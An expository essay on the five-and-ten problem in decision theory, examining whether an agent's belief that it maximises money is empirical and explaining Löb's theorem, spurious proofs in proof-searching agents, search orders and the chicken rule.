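# Can an agent assume that it maximises money, or must it find out from what it does?

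## The five-and-ten argument and the objection to its premise

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values. An agent can take $5 or $10. It prefers more money to less and nothing else is at stake, so it should take the $10. But an agent that also reasons about its own choice can conclude that it should take the $5, through steps that each seem reasonable. People do not get stuck on this in practice. The problem matters to those who try to write down a complete procedure for choosing, for instance as a computer program, because a program has no common sense to correct the procedure when it goes wrong.

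In this version of the five-and-ten argument, the trouble starts when the agent uses as a premise its belief that it is a money-maximiser, meaning an agent that takes whichever available option yields the most money. A natural objection is that no agent may assume this, because whether it maximises money depends on what it does, and an agent that takes the $5 has just learned that it doesn't. The objection is partly right, but how far depends on what kind of claim "I maximise money" is.

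### Where the argument comes from

lukeprog's *So You Want to Save the World* is a list of open research problems that was on the internet forum LessWrong by July 2012. It mentions the "5-and-10 problem" as a bug in timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed in 2010 as an alternative to the standard theories. The entry drew a puzzled comment, then an explanation by Stuart Armstrong that somebody pasted in, then a correction from a commenter who thought that Armstrong had described a different problem. In the corrected version the agent reasons like this:

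1. My options are $5 and $10.
2. Suppose that I take the $5.
3. I know that I am a money-maximiser (the comment has "money-optimizer").
4. Then, if I take the $5, it must be more money than the $10.
5. That makes the $5 the better option, so I should take it.

Armstrong's agent goes wrong in a different way. It works out that it will never take the $5, so "I take the $5" is false. It then applies the rule of classical logic that a false statement implies anything, including that taking the $5 brings an enormous payoff. The wiki entry *5-and-10* (last edited by Mateusz Bagiński in March 2026) gives both versions. In another, proof-based version, the agent searches for proofs about what its own actions lead to. Fallenstein wrote up work on this version from a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*,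 and credited earlier work by Vladimir Slepnev, Yudkowsky and others. A later post, *demons from the 5 and 10verse*, names Scott Garrabrant of MIRI as the first to characterise the error formally, which seems inconsistent with those acknowledgements.

Someone in the thread under *So You Want to Save the World* also explained where the informal argument fails. An agent deciding what to do has to consider hypotheticals in which its action takes each possible value, including "I take the $5". Considering this hypothetical is fine, but the agent's mistake is what it concludes from it, because the conclusion produces an action that no longer depends on comparing $5 with $10. All five steps still go through if the $10 is replaced with $5,000, and the same steps recommend the $10 if the agent starts from "suppose that I take the $10". The agent's action therefore depends only on which supposition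 it happened to try first.

Another participant remarked that an agent unable to solve this would be considerably less intelligent than a human. A reply in the thread agreed that such an agent would be unlikely to build interstellar spaceships, but said that knowing this does not help anybody build an agent that is immune to the error. The reply seems right, because the conclusion is clearly absurd but it is much harder to say which step a reasoner must not take, especially since step 4 is often good reasoning about somebody else. For example, if a friend who cares only about money leaves a $10 note on the table and pockets the $5 note, a sensible onlooker will wonder whether the $10 note is fake.

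### The objection

The objection appears in a comment on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post that questions one step of the proof-based version. The commenter returned to the informal argument and found "a sleight of hand" in step 3. On this view, the agent's claim to be a money-optimizer is "not a mathematical statement, but an empirical one", which the agent can test by observing its own actions. If it takes the $5, it is not a money-optimizer, even if it initially thought it was.

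The commenter's objection relies on an old philosophical distinction between analytic and empirical claims. An analytic claim, such as "bachelors are unmarried", is true by the meaning of its words, so no observation could refute it. An empirical claim depends on how the world is, and observation can count against it. (Philosophers disagree over whether mathematics is analytic, but either way nobody refutes a theorem by looking at the world.) The objection is that the five-and-ten reasoner treats an empirical claim as if it were analytic. An agent's self-model, which is what it believes about itself, including its values and how it chooses, should be as open to revision as its other beliefs about the world. The reasoner instead holds its self-model fixed and adjusts its other beliefs to fit.

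The same idea had already come up in the older thread, with two agents. A participant argued that if agent A sees B, a supposed money-optimizer, choose $5 over $10, A should presumably stop assuming that B's choice depends on which sum is larger. The reply was that getting to the comparison of $5 and $10 correctly "is the whole point of the exercise." A better theory of B is worth having, but an agent that is still deciding has not yet seen any choice made and needs a ranking of its options. A defender of the empirical objection has to show that the objection provides that ranking.

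### Three claims that cannot all be true

Behind the argument stand three claims, here with a name for each:

- *Maximiser*: I maximise money.
- *Choice*: I take the $5.
- *Prices*: $10 is more than $5, and I know it.

Any two of them can be true together, but not all three if the agent can really take either note. The words "and I know it" are needed because an agent that tries to get the most money but misreads the notes might well take the $5.

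The faulty reasoner keeps *Maximiser* and *Choice* and gives up *Prices*. It is hard to believe that anyone would do this by rejecting arithmetic, but less strange if the agent doubts the $10 note instead. In *demons from the 5 and 10verse*, which treats the error as common among humans, the person at the table wonders whether the $10 is counterfeit or poisoned, or whether the whole offer is a trap. Someone with enough imagination can always find such a reason. One commenter on the post doubted that anyone in recorded history had ever taken $5 over $10 through this sort of faulty self-reference, and the post gives no examples of anyone doing so. But it does show how a reasoner that accepts arithmetic might make the faulty inference.

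The objector gives up the assumption that the agent maximises money. If I take the $5, then I am not a money-maximiser, and the $10 note is still worth $10. This lets the agent compare its options again. It gets $5 if it supposes that it takes the $5, and $10 if it supposes that it takes the $10, so it can rank the two. The revised self-model doesn't affect the ranking. The objection therefore meets the demand made in the older thread, at least for an agent that already knows both payoffs.

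A careful reasoner who is sure of *Maximiser* and *Prices* can keep both and give up *Choice*. It reasons that it maximises money and the $10 is more, so it does not take the $5. Mathematicians reason this way whenever they suppose something, derive a contradiction and discard the supposition. The reasoner in the five-and-ten argument reached the same contradiction but kept the supposition, even though it was the only one of the three claims it had no grounds for. Armstrong's agent correctly discards *Choice* at first, but goes wrong because it keeps using the discarded statement as the "if" part of further inferences. An agent can safely give up the supposition only if it has some other way to say what taking the $5 would have brought.

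A reply under *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises the question of what the agent might be thinking in the world where it decides to take the $5. The faulty reasoner answers that the agent has spotted something wrong with the $10. The objector answers that the agent cares about something besides money, or chooses badly. The careful reasoner answers that there is no such world. The words "suppose that I take the $5" don't determine which answer to give, and much depends on whether the agent is supposing the act or has discovered that it performed it. The objector's phrase about observing one's actions fits discovery, but step 2 of the argument is only a supposition.

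### What "I maximise money" could mean

The choice among the three repairs depends on how firmly the agent may hold *Maximiser*, a sentence with at least four readings that differ on this point.

Read as a definition, the premise records what a word means. "A money-maximiser takes whichever available option yields the most money" is analytic, meaning that a convention about words makes it true, so no number of $5 choices could count against it. But it doesn't establish that any particular agent is a money-maximiser. To make "I maximise money" itself analytic, somebody would have to redefine another word, for example by letting "worth more" mean "what I take". The agent could then never be wrong about whether it maximises money, but it could get no advice from the sentence either. "The $5 is worth more" would mean only that the agent takes the $5, which doesn't support the conclusion "I should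 take it".

For computer programs the sentence can be a theorem, so the commenter is too quick to call it "not a mathematical statement". Suppose the agent is a short program that reads two numbers, compares them and returns the option with the larger one. We can prove from the source code that it always does so, and a single input for which it returned the option with the smaller number would refute the claim. The theorem describes the program's decision rule, the procedure that turns an agent's beliefs and values into a choice. The agents in the formal literature are of this kind. In the work that Fallenstein builds on, an agent takes an action only if it has found a proof that the action leads to its goal. This is true of the agent by construction, so nobody had to observe its behaviour to find it out.

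Designing a program to maximise money does not make it a maximiser, though. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes an agent that first looks for a proof that the $5 is better, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. According to the proof-based argument, it finds such a proof and so takes the $5. Its programmer may call it a money-maximiser, but we can prove that it isn't one without running the code. A theorem about code also can't show on its own that a machine will get the most money. A rule that provably picks the option with the highest estimated payoff gets the most money only if the estimates are good, and whether a particular machine runs that code without faults is also an empirical question.

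For a person, or for any physical system whose workings nobody has proved anything about, "I maximise money" is an empirical generalisation. A long record of taking the larger sum supports it, and so does knowledge of the mechanism behind that record. If the claim means "always", a single exception refutes it. In practice, one odd choice has several possible explanations, and how far it counts against the self-model depends on how likely the other explanations were beforehand. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an onlooker is 99% sure that the agent is a money-maximiser. A money-maximiser takes the wrong note by accident once in a thousand choices (so the claim is now "nearly always"), and an agent that is not a money-maximiser takes either note with equal chance. There is also one chance in ten thousand that the $10 note is a fake, which a money-maximiser would notice. The agent takes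 the $5. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, the onlooker should now think it about 82% likely that the agent is not a money-maximiser, about 16% likely that it is one and took the $5 by accident, and less than 2% likely that the $10 note is a fake.

On figures like these, the objector is right about which belief should be given up. If the onlooker is instead certain that the agent maximises money, a slip becomes the most likely explanation, at about 91%, and the probability of a fake note rises to 9%. If the onlooker also rules out slips, the probability of a fake note rises to 100%, which is step 4 of the five-and-ten argument. The conclusion that the $5 is the better note is forced only if the agent's model of itself allows no error in its values or its execution. With modest doubt about either, most of the probability goes to other explanations.

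The sentence can also express a commitment, as when somebody says "I keep my promises" and means it as a resolution. An agent makes a commitment rather than inferring it from evidence, and then keeps or breaks it. If the agent took the $5, it would break its commitment and should put the $5 back, but it would have no reason to revise its view of the notes. A participant in the discussion under *demons from the 5 and 10verse* recommended something close to this. They argued that the error comes from treating one's behaviour as evidence of what kind of agent one is, and that one should instead know what one values and act accordingly. An agent with this kind of commitment still has to check which note is larger. Whether it may also treat the commitment as a forecast of what it will do while it is still deliberating is a harder question, because step 4 relies on that forecast.

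The five-and-ten argument needs a premise that is both certain and informative about this particular agent. The definition is certain but does not describe the agent. The generalisation describes the agent, but no accurate record of its behaviour can make it certain. A commitment does not report what the agent does. The empirical objection therefore succeeds against a person or robot who argues in the five-and-ten way. It does not refute the theorem, because a program that can prove things about its own source code may have a premise that is both certain and informative about itself, in which case its self-model is not merely empirical.

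### When the agent does not know the payoffs

The objection's second limit is that it relies on the agent knowing that one option pays $5 and the other $10. This knowledge let the objector keep the payoffs and revise the self-model. A commenter under *demons from the 5 and 10verse* pointed out that in the general case the agent does not know the payoffs in advance, so the second option might hold $10 or $3. If "decision A" and "decision B" replace the sums, the argument appears to prove that whichever option the agent chooses is the better one. Another participant summarised the fallacy as "Whatever I choose, that is sufficient evidence that it was the right choice".

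This variant drops *Prices*, which removes the contradiction. "I maximise money", "I take A" and "A pays more" are consistent, and inferring the third from the first two is sound if a reliable chooser has already made the choice. Suppose that one envelope holds $10 and the other $3, that nobody else knows which is which, and that a chooser who looks inside both picks the larger sum 95 times in 100. An onlooker who sees the chooser leave with envelope A should be 95% confident that A holds the $10. The chooser can use the same inference. If it remembers next week that it took A but has forgotten the amounts, its past choice is good evidence of what they were.

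The same evidence doesn't help the agent before it chooses. Suppose it reasons from its 95% reliability alone, without looking inside the envelopes. If it takes A, then A holds the $10 with probability 0.95, so it can expect 0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $3 = $9.65. The same calculation gives $9.65 for B. The agent must therefore choose by something unrelated to the money, such as which envelope it thought of first. It will then be right half the time and collect $6.50 on average. The 95% figure describes an agent that looks inside the envelopes, so it doesn't apply to one that relies on the figure instead of looking.

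Certainty makes this worse, as it did with the banknotes. Suppose the agent's prior information makes it 80% likely that B holds the $10. With a reliability of 95%, the supposition "I take A" makes it 83% likely that A is the better envelope, while "I take B" makes it 99% likely that B is. The ranking still favours B, but only because of the prior information. With a reliability of 100%, both figures become 100%, so the prior information no longer affects the ranking and an agent that trusts itself completely is again choosing by whim.

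The empirical objection does not help at this stage either, because taking A cannot refute "I maximise money" when nobody knows what A holds. The objector's test requires knowing the payoffs independently of the choice. If the envelopes are open, choosing the $3 is evidence against the self-model. If they are shut and the self-model is secure on other grounds, choosing A is evidence that A is better. A single choice cannot support both inferences, because each assumes what the other is meant to establish. *demons from the 5 and 10verse* describes how people miss this. They predict their own behaviour and then check whether the prediction comes true, which it does because they produce the behaviour themselves. Similarly, if an agent decides on A because A must be better, taking A does not confirm that belief, since the agent would have taken A whether or not it was better.

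## What an agent can prove about itself from its own program

A program that can read its own source code seems better placed than a person to know whether it maximises money, because it can try to prove from the code what it will do instead of watching its own choices. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that face agents who are part of the world they reason about, gives a very short program that proves things about itself in this way. Offered a choice between $5 and $10, the program takes the $5 because of what it has proved about itself.

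### The agent and its universe

The example consists of two programs. The universe, U, pays whatever the agent takes: it returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent, A, is a more exact version of the one in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*:

1. Spend some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
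2. If the search finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise return 10.

The two programs can refer to each other's code, and A can refer to its own, through a standard programming technique called quining. A has full information about the payoffs. Yet it returns 5 whenever it searches for long enough. This is surprising because the $5 doesn't pay more than the $10, so one would expect A to find no proof that it does and to fall back on the $10.

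### Provability and Löb's theorem

The proofs that A looks for are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms and rules for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, their runs, and proofs, so PA can also express claims about programs and about what PA itself proves.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, distinguishes "PA ⊢ φ" from "□φ", and the argument depends on this distinction. "PA ⊢ φ" is a statement we make about PA from outside it, and means that PA has a proof of the sentence φ. "□φ" is a sentence of arithmetic, and means that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. A proof in PA can therefore assume □φ and derive its consequences, whether or not φ has a proof.

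Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, connects the two. If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ. In words, if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", PA proves φ itself. The hypothesis looks as though it should be easy to satisfy. Most people who use PA believe that whatever it proves is true, so "if φ is provable, then φ" seems harmless for any φ at all. But PA can prove it only for those sentences that it can prove anyway. The usual proof goes as follows:

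1. By the same sort of self-reference as in quining, build a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ".
2. Suppose that S is provable. Then PA proves "if S is provable, then φ", because that is equivalent to S. PA also proves that S is provable, because it can check the proof. So PA proves φ. PA can go through this reasoning itself, which gives PA ⊢ (□S → □φ).
3. By hypothesis PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), so PA ⊢ (□S → φ).
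4. The sentence "□S → φ" is equivalent to S, so PA proves S.
5. Since PA proves S, it also proves □S, and from □S and step 3 it proves φ.

MIRI's papers on AI often cite Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about arithmetic. *New report* (2015), MIRI's announcement of Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the subject, explains that they cite it because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The agent A does this when it searches for proofs about what A returns.

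### Why the program takes the $5

Let P be the statement "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The first half is plainly true, and the second half looks plainly false. The derivation in *Embedded Agency*, with each step written out, is this:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then A will find the proof, given enough time. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
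4. "A returns 10" is false, and a false statement implies anything, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 used nothing but the text of the two programs, so PA can go through them too, and PA ⊢ (□P → P).
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.
7. A proof of P therefore exists. A finds it and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad result, a conclusion that is true only because the agent does not take that action. P is true because A returns 5. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes A more likely to find the proof.

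A begins with no information about its choice, whereas Armstrong's agent first works out what it will do. Step 1 is only an assumption that a proof exists, and Löb's theorem turns that assumption into an actual proof.

The words "given enough time" in step 2 need some care because A stops searching at some limit, while □P covers proofs of any length. Andrew Critch closed this gap with a bounded form of Löb's theorem, in which "provable" means "provable in at most k symbols". It applies when k is large enough, but nobody has a practical figure for how large that is. Levine lists this as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion can be when its hypothesis has a proof k symbols long. He suggests starting by running bounded searches for two explicit programs in a weak formal system and recording the smallest k at which the effect appears.

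The effect is well established. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework for such programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One of its programs, DupocBot, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Against a copy of itself, it cooperates only if it first finds a proof that this same program cooperates. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that for a large enough limit this proof exists and both copies cooperate, even though the condition might seem to lead to an endless regress and so to defection. A proof about A's behaviour likewise brings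 that behaviour about, but A loses $5 as a result, whereas DupocBot and its copy both gain.

### The missing premise

None of these seven steps uses the premise "I maximise money". Step 2 depends on a line of A's code, and it would hold even if the programmer had no reason for writing that line. The empirical objection applies to an agent that is too sure of its own values, but A has no beliefs about its values and still takes the $5. So a version of the five-and-ten problem remains even if every agent accepts the objection.

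Once "maximises money" has an exact meaning, whether A maximises money is a mathematical question, as it is for any program whose code is known. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that search for proofs under updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses the policy it would have wanted to follow before learning its situation. The paper considers universes in which the payoff depends only on the action that the agent's program returns, so one can swap in another program and see what it earns. "A maximises money" can then mean that no program put in A's place would earn more. If A searches for long enough, it earns 5, but the program "return 10" earns 10, so A does not maximise money in this sense.

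The statements that A searches for can't supply this meaning. Because A returns 5, "if A returns 10 then U returns y" is true for y = 0, y = 5 and y = 10 alike, so these statements don't provide the single value for the $10 that is needed to rank the options. Swapping programs does provide a single value, but someone must first specify which part of the world is the agent. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could search for proofs about all the programs that might stand in its place, and would then evaluate its options correctly. He studies agents that search for proofs about their own program because he wants to understand agents that can, for example, recognise copies of themselves elsewhere in the world by deduction, which requires reasoning about what their own program does.

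*Decision Theory* (2018), by Demski (posting as abramdemski) and Garrabrant, is an earlier version of the same material. A reader fairly objected in the comments that the program was never written to pick the largest payoff, so its failure to do so is not a problem. Demski agreed that the program does not compute a maximum, but said that it looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't thought about spurious proofs, and that somebody had seriously proposed something like it. On this account, the programmer is the one who falsely believes that A maximises money.

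### Whether the agent finds the proof it needs

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* disputes the step from "P is provable" to "A returns 5" for one kind of agent but accepts it for another. The first kind searches for any proof that ranks its options and acts on the first one it finds. Even if P is provable, this agent might first find a proof favouring the $10. It would have to prove that this won't happen, and in general it can't. The second kind is built to look only for a proof of P. The step is then sound, but the author finds the result uninteresting because such an agent either returns 5 or runs forever, and could never have taken the $10.

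The program A in *Embedded Agency* stops searching early only if it finds a proof that favours the $5, and it then returns 5. It ignores other proofs, including the proof that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 10, which is easy to find from the code of U. So if a proof of P exists within the time limit, A returns 5 regardless of what it finds earlier, and the step is sound. Unlike an agent built to look only for P, A can also return 10, and does so if its search is too short to find a proof that favours the $5.

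Part of the complaint is correct. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because the program treats the two notes differently: it takes the $5 if it finds a proof, and the $10 by default. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Eigil Rischel at first thought that the same argument must also work for the $10, making the system inconsistent. He then saw that it doesn't, because A needs only to find a proof to return 5, but must fail to find any proof that favours the $5 to return 10. PA cannot infer "A returns 10" from "there is a proof that the $10 is better" without showing that no rival proof exists, and PA cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable. (An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if PA proved that even one sentence was unprovable, it would have proved its own consistency.) A time limit makes some such questions decidable, because one can check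 every proof up to the limit, but here the check would find the spurious proof.

The objection is correct for agents that treat their options alike, and Benson-Tilsen had made the same point years before. His agent looks for a proof of the form "if I take this action, I get this much" for each action, then takes the action with the highest figure. He writes out the reasoning that leads such an agent to take the $5 and marks two steps that the agent can't always carry out. Both steps infer "the agent finds that proof" from "there is a proof". If the agent could always make these inferences, it could prove in the same way that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. To complete the argument, the agent must know something about the order of its search, for instance that any proof of "the $10 pays 0" would come before any proof that the $10 pays something else.

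He then studies agents that do know this. To remove the difference between what is provable and what the agent finds, he gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given statement. The only search order left is the order in which the agent asks about possible payoffs. For each action, it accepts the first payoff for which the oracle answers yes.

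Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent first checks whether the $5 pays 5 and whether the $10 pays 0. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, PA would also prove "if I take the $10, I get 0", and the agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5. It would then take the $5 and not the $10. So by Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

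Other orders give other results. If the agent first asks whether each note pays 10, it takes the $10. If it first asks whether each note pays 0, and settles ties in favour of the $10, it also takes the $10, but only because it has found a spurious proof that the $5 pays nothing. There are nine ways to choose the two opening questions. With ties going to the $10, Benson-Tilsen's general theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 in two of them, where it first asks whether the $10 pays 0 and whether the $5 pays some higher amount. The order of the questions, which most programmers would regard as a matter of convenience, can therefore cost the agent $5. He also proves that only one kind of order guarantees the best result in every such universe. It starts from the highest possible payoff for every action, and it works much like the chicken rule, which tells the agent to take an action at once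 if it proves that it will not take it.

### Short proofs and proofs from elsewhere

Demski and Garrabrant describe a variant of A that looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever action has the better proven outcome. In the simple universe it takes the $10, because it can prove from the code of U, in a few lines, that each note pays its face value.

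This success depends on U being easy to analyse. If we replace U with a program that always gives the same payoffs but is much harder to analyse, the honest proof becomes long because it has to work through the complications. The spurious proof hardly grows, because it needs only the fact that the agent doesn't take the $10, not what the universe would have done if it had. Beyond some level of complexity, the spurious proof is shorter and the agent finds it first. Most situations where anyone would want such an agent are more complicated than U, so success with U is weak evidence that the design is safe.

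In 2012, Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* described this danger and an agent whose failure does not depend on search order. The agent can take action 1, which pays 5, or another action, which pays 10. A separate program gives it a proof, which the agent checks. If the proof validly shows that one action pays a certain sum and that any other action pays no more, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem itself.

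Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5". The supplying program searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then gives it to the agent. If X is provable, the program finds the proof, and the agent checks it, takes action 1 and gets 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because the agent took action 1, which makes its "if" part false. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

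The agent never uses its own means of solving the problem, so even perfect ones would make no difference. It would accept a valid proof for any action, so it has no built-in bias towards action 1. Only the supplier looks for a proof of one particular statement. Checking every line of that proof does not protect the agent, although it would normally seem enough, because the spurious proof is valid. Slepnev concludes that an agent of this type cannot use just any source of valid proofs. He adds that a source of spurious proofs can arise by accident. If the code that handles the $10 runs through a long computation before it pays, a search that favours short proofs may deliver the spurious one. If that long branch paid 0 instead of 10, the same search might lead the agent to the right action by a spurious proof, and a programmer who tested only that case would see nothing wrong.

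### Why the agent cannot prove itself trustworthy

It might seem that the agent lacks a guarantee of its own good judgement. If it could prove "whatever I conclude is best, is best", it would have a mathematical version of "I maximise money" to use as a premise. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent system of the relevant kind. Suppose that the agent's system proves both of these sentences:

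- If I can prove that the $5 is the better option, it is the better option.
- If I can prove that the $10 is the better option, it is the better option.

By Löb's theorem, the system then proves both that the $5 is the better option and that the $10 is. If it also proves that they can't both be better, it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so the general guarantee makes the agent's conclusions worthless.

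The same reasoning gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A discussion under *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* uses the example of 2 + 2 = 5. PA disproves 2 + 2 = 5, so for PA the sentence "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved either sentence, it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5, by Löb's theorem.

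None of this is a reason to doubt what PA proves, and an agent can still use any result it has already proved. Once it has proved that 10 is more than 5, for example, it can act on that. But according to *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026), a system can establish the principle "if I prove this, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent therefore cannot endorse in advance conclusions that it has not yet reached. This matters most when it has to rely on the conclusions of another agent, such as its later self or a more capable program that it is about to build. The difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) places work on it among attempts to let an agent reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too cautious.

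The missing principle can be added to PA as axioms, but the resulting system lacks the same principle for its own proofs. For every sentence φ, the new system has the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ". If PA proves only truths, the new system is consistent, and it can prove that PA is consistent. But it also proves sentences that PA does not, and the new axioms don't cover those. Covering them takes a still stronger system, and *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* describes the result as an endless regress. Trying to stop the regress with an axiom that covers its own system makes that system inconsistent, by the argument about the two notes.

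The stronger system wouldn't help A anyway. If A searched for proofs in PA plus the new axioms, all seven steps of the derivation would still hold, with "provable" now meaning provable in the stronger system. Adding axioms gives A more proofs to find without removing any.

Current work mostly no longer requires the agent to prove things about itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent has no wish to modify itself, which they treat as a form of trusting its later decisions. They build on Armstrong's remark that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents assign probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the possible payoffs. They sketch proofs that, under certain assumptions, no self-modifying action looks strictly better to such an agent than the best action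 that leaves it unchanged.

One of the assumptions, close to "I know that I am a maximiser", is that the agent is certain its action will be the output of its decision rule, although it doesn't know which action that will be. This doesn't guarantee that the agent gets the most money, since its estimates may be wrong. Given this certainty, the agent can deliberate only while it doesn't know how its estimates will come out. If it were also certain that its estimate for the $10 would be higher, it would give probability zero to taking the $5. The expected payoff given that it takes the $5 would then be undefined, since the formula divides by that probability.

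Another assumption is that the agent expects a future choice by its own rule to turn out at least as well as the best option it can now identify. This is the probabilistic counterpart of "whatever I conclude is best, is best", and Demski and colleagues consider it too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They describe the results as preliminary sketches, which also restrict each self-modification to a single response. So probabilistic reasoning removes the contradiction that Löb's theorem produced, but the results assume the agent's confidence in its own judgement, which nobody has yet derived from a realistic account of an agent with limited computing power.

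### From the program to the machine that runs it

PA can prove only mathematical claims about the program's text here, such as "Program A returns 5", and a proof settles them. "I am program A, running on sound hardware" is an empirical claim about a physical object. An agent can support it by reading the file it believes to be its own code, or by comparing its past outputs with what the code should have produced. But the file may be out of date, somebody may have altered the copy in memory, and a circuit may fail on the next run.

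The short program provably returns the larger of two numbers. If a machine that is meant to be running it reads 5 and 10 and returns 5, the proof still holds, but we have to give up the belief that the machine was running the program correctly. The commenter's remark about observing one's own actions applies to a computer here, because the machine's behaviour can show that the proof isn't about this machine.

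Abstract models of agents often leave out the claim that the hardware runs the program correctly. Demski and colleagues treat the details of the hardware as unimportant so long as it runs the software faithfully. That is reasonable in a theory of decision procedures, but the result then holds only if the hardware does so, which is an empirical question. In a comment on *Decision Theory*, dxu pointed out that physics has no labels marking which parts of the world are a computer's inputs, outputs or processor. Something in the world can interfere with any of those parts, and an agent whose model of the world leaves out its own hardware has no reason to protect it.

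An agent can never be certain of its hardware, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little doubt often does not get rid of the spurious proof. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%. Suppose that the agent accepts a proof that the $10 pays nothing if everything is as it believes, and gives a 5% chance to some other situation in which both notes pay their face value. It then expects 0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 from the $10, and $5 from the $5. It therefore takes the $5, which keeps the claim about the $10 true in the main case. With these figures, the agent would choose the $10 only if its doubt exceeded 50%.

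Doubt has even less room to help in the original program. The program searches for proofs about a text that happens to be its own, and acts on what it finds. Neither "I am program A" nor "I maximise money" is a premise of the derivation, so uncertainty about the program's identity could affect the outcome only if somebody rewrote the program.

Doubt about its hardware can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left-hand path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong too. It therefore expects bad results from going right, and goes left. Because the probability of going right is no longer zero, the agent can calculate an expected payoff for it. But that is the payoff for going right with damaged circuits, and the agent needed to know the payoff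 for going right in working order.

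## Decision procedures that keep self-knowledge from misleading the agent

The repairs in the literature change the decision rule, because giving the agent more proofs or a little doubt about its hardware does not make it take the $10. All of these repairs limit what the agent can conclude about its own choice before making it.

### The chicken rule

The oldest repair adds one instruction to the start of the program: if you can prove that you will not take some action, take it at once. Benson-Tilsen credits this chicken rule to Vladimir Nesov, on the strength of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The name comes from the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Slepnev's agent can ask a halting oracle what PA proves, and it works as follows:

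1. If PA proves that you do not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose this agent faces the two notes. PA proves from the code of the universe that the agent gets 5 if it takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. If PA also proved the spurious statement that the agent gets 0 if it takes the $10, then taking the $10 would have to bring both 10 and 0. PA would therefore prove that the agent does not take the $10. But step 1 makes the agent take a note that PA proves it won't take, so PA would have proved something false. This can't happen if PA proves only truths. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs, 5 and 10, and takes the $10.

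The rule also removes the assumption that Löb's theorem needs, which is that if the agent provably takes the $5, it does take it. PA could prove this for some agents that don't follow the rule. For an agent that does, a proof that it takes the $5 is also a proof that it doesn't take the $10, and the agent would respond to that proof by taking the $10.

The agent never acts on step 1, but having that instruction in the program is enough to prevent PA from proving which note the agent takes, even though the program is deterministic. Somebody who assumes that PA proves only truths can work out which note it takes, as in the argument above. The agent can't repeat that argument within PA, so its ignorance of its own choice depends on the system it reasons in.

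### Why other search orders are unsafe

Benson-Tilsen's agents, which record the first payoff that the oracle confirms for each action, have no separate chicken step. He shows that the order of their questions can serve the same purpose. The first question about each note is whether it pays infinity, a made-up payoff larger than any real one. PA could prove "if I take this note, I get infinity" only by proving that the agent doesn't take the note. The agent would then take that note, or another one for which it had also recorded infinity, and PA would again have proved a falsehood. So the oracle answers no to every first question, and its later answers are reliable.

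His Corollary 4.6 states that this is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result when the designer knows the actions and the possible payoffs, but not which action brings which payoff. If the payoffs have an upper limit, the agent can start by asking about that limit instead of infinity.

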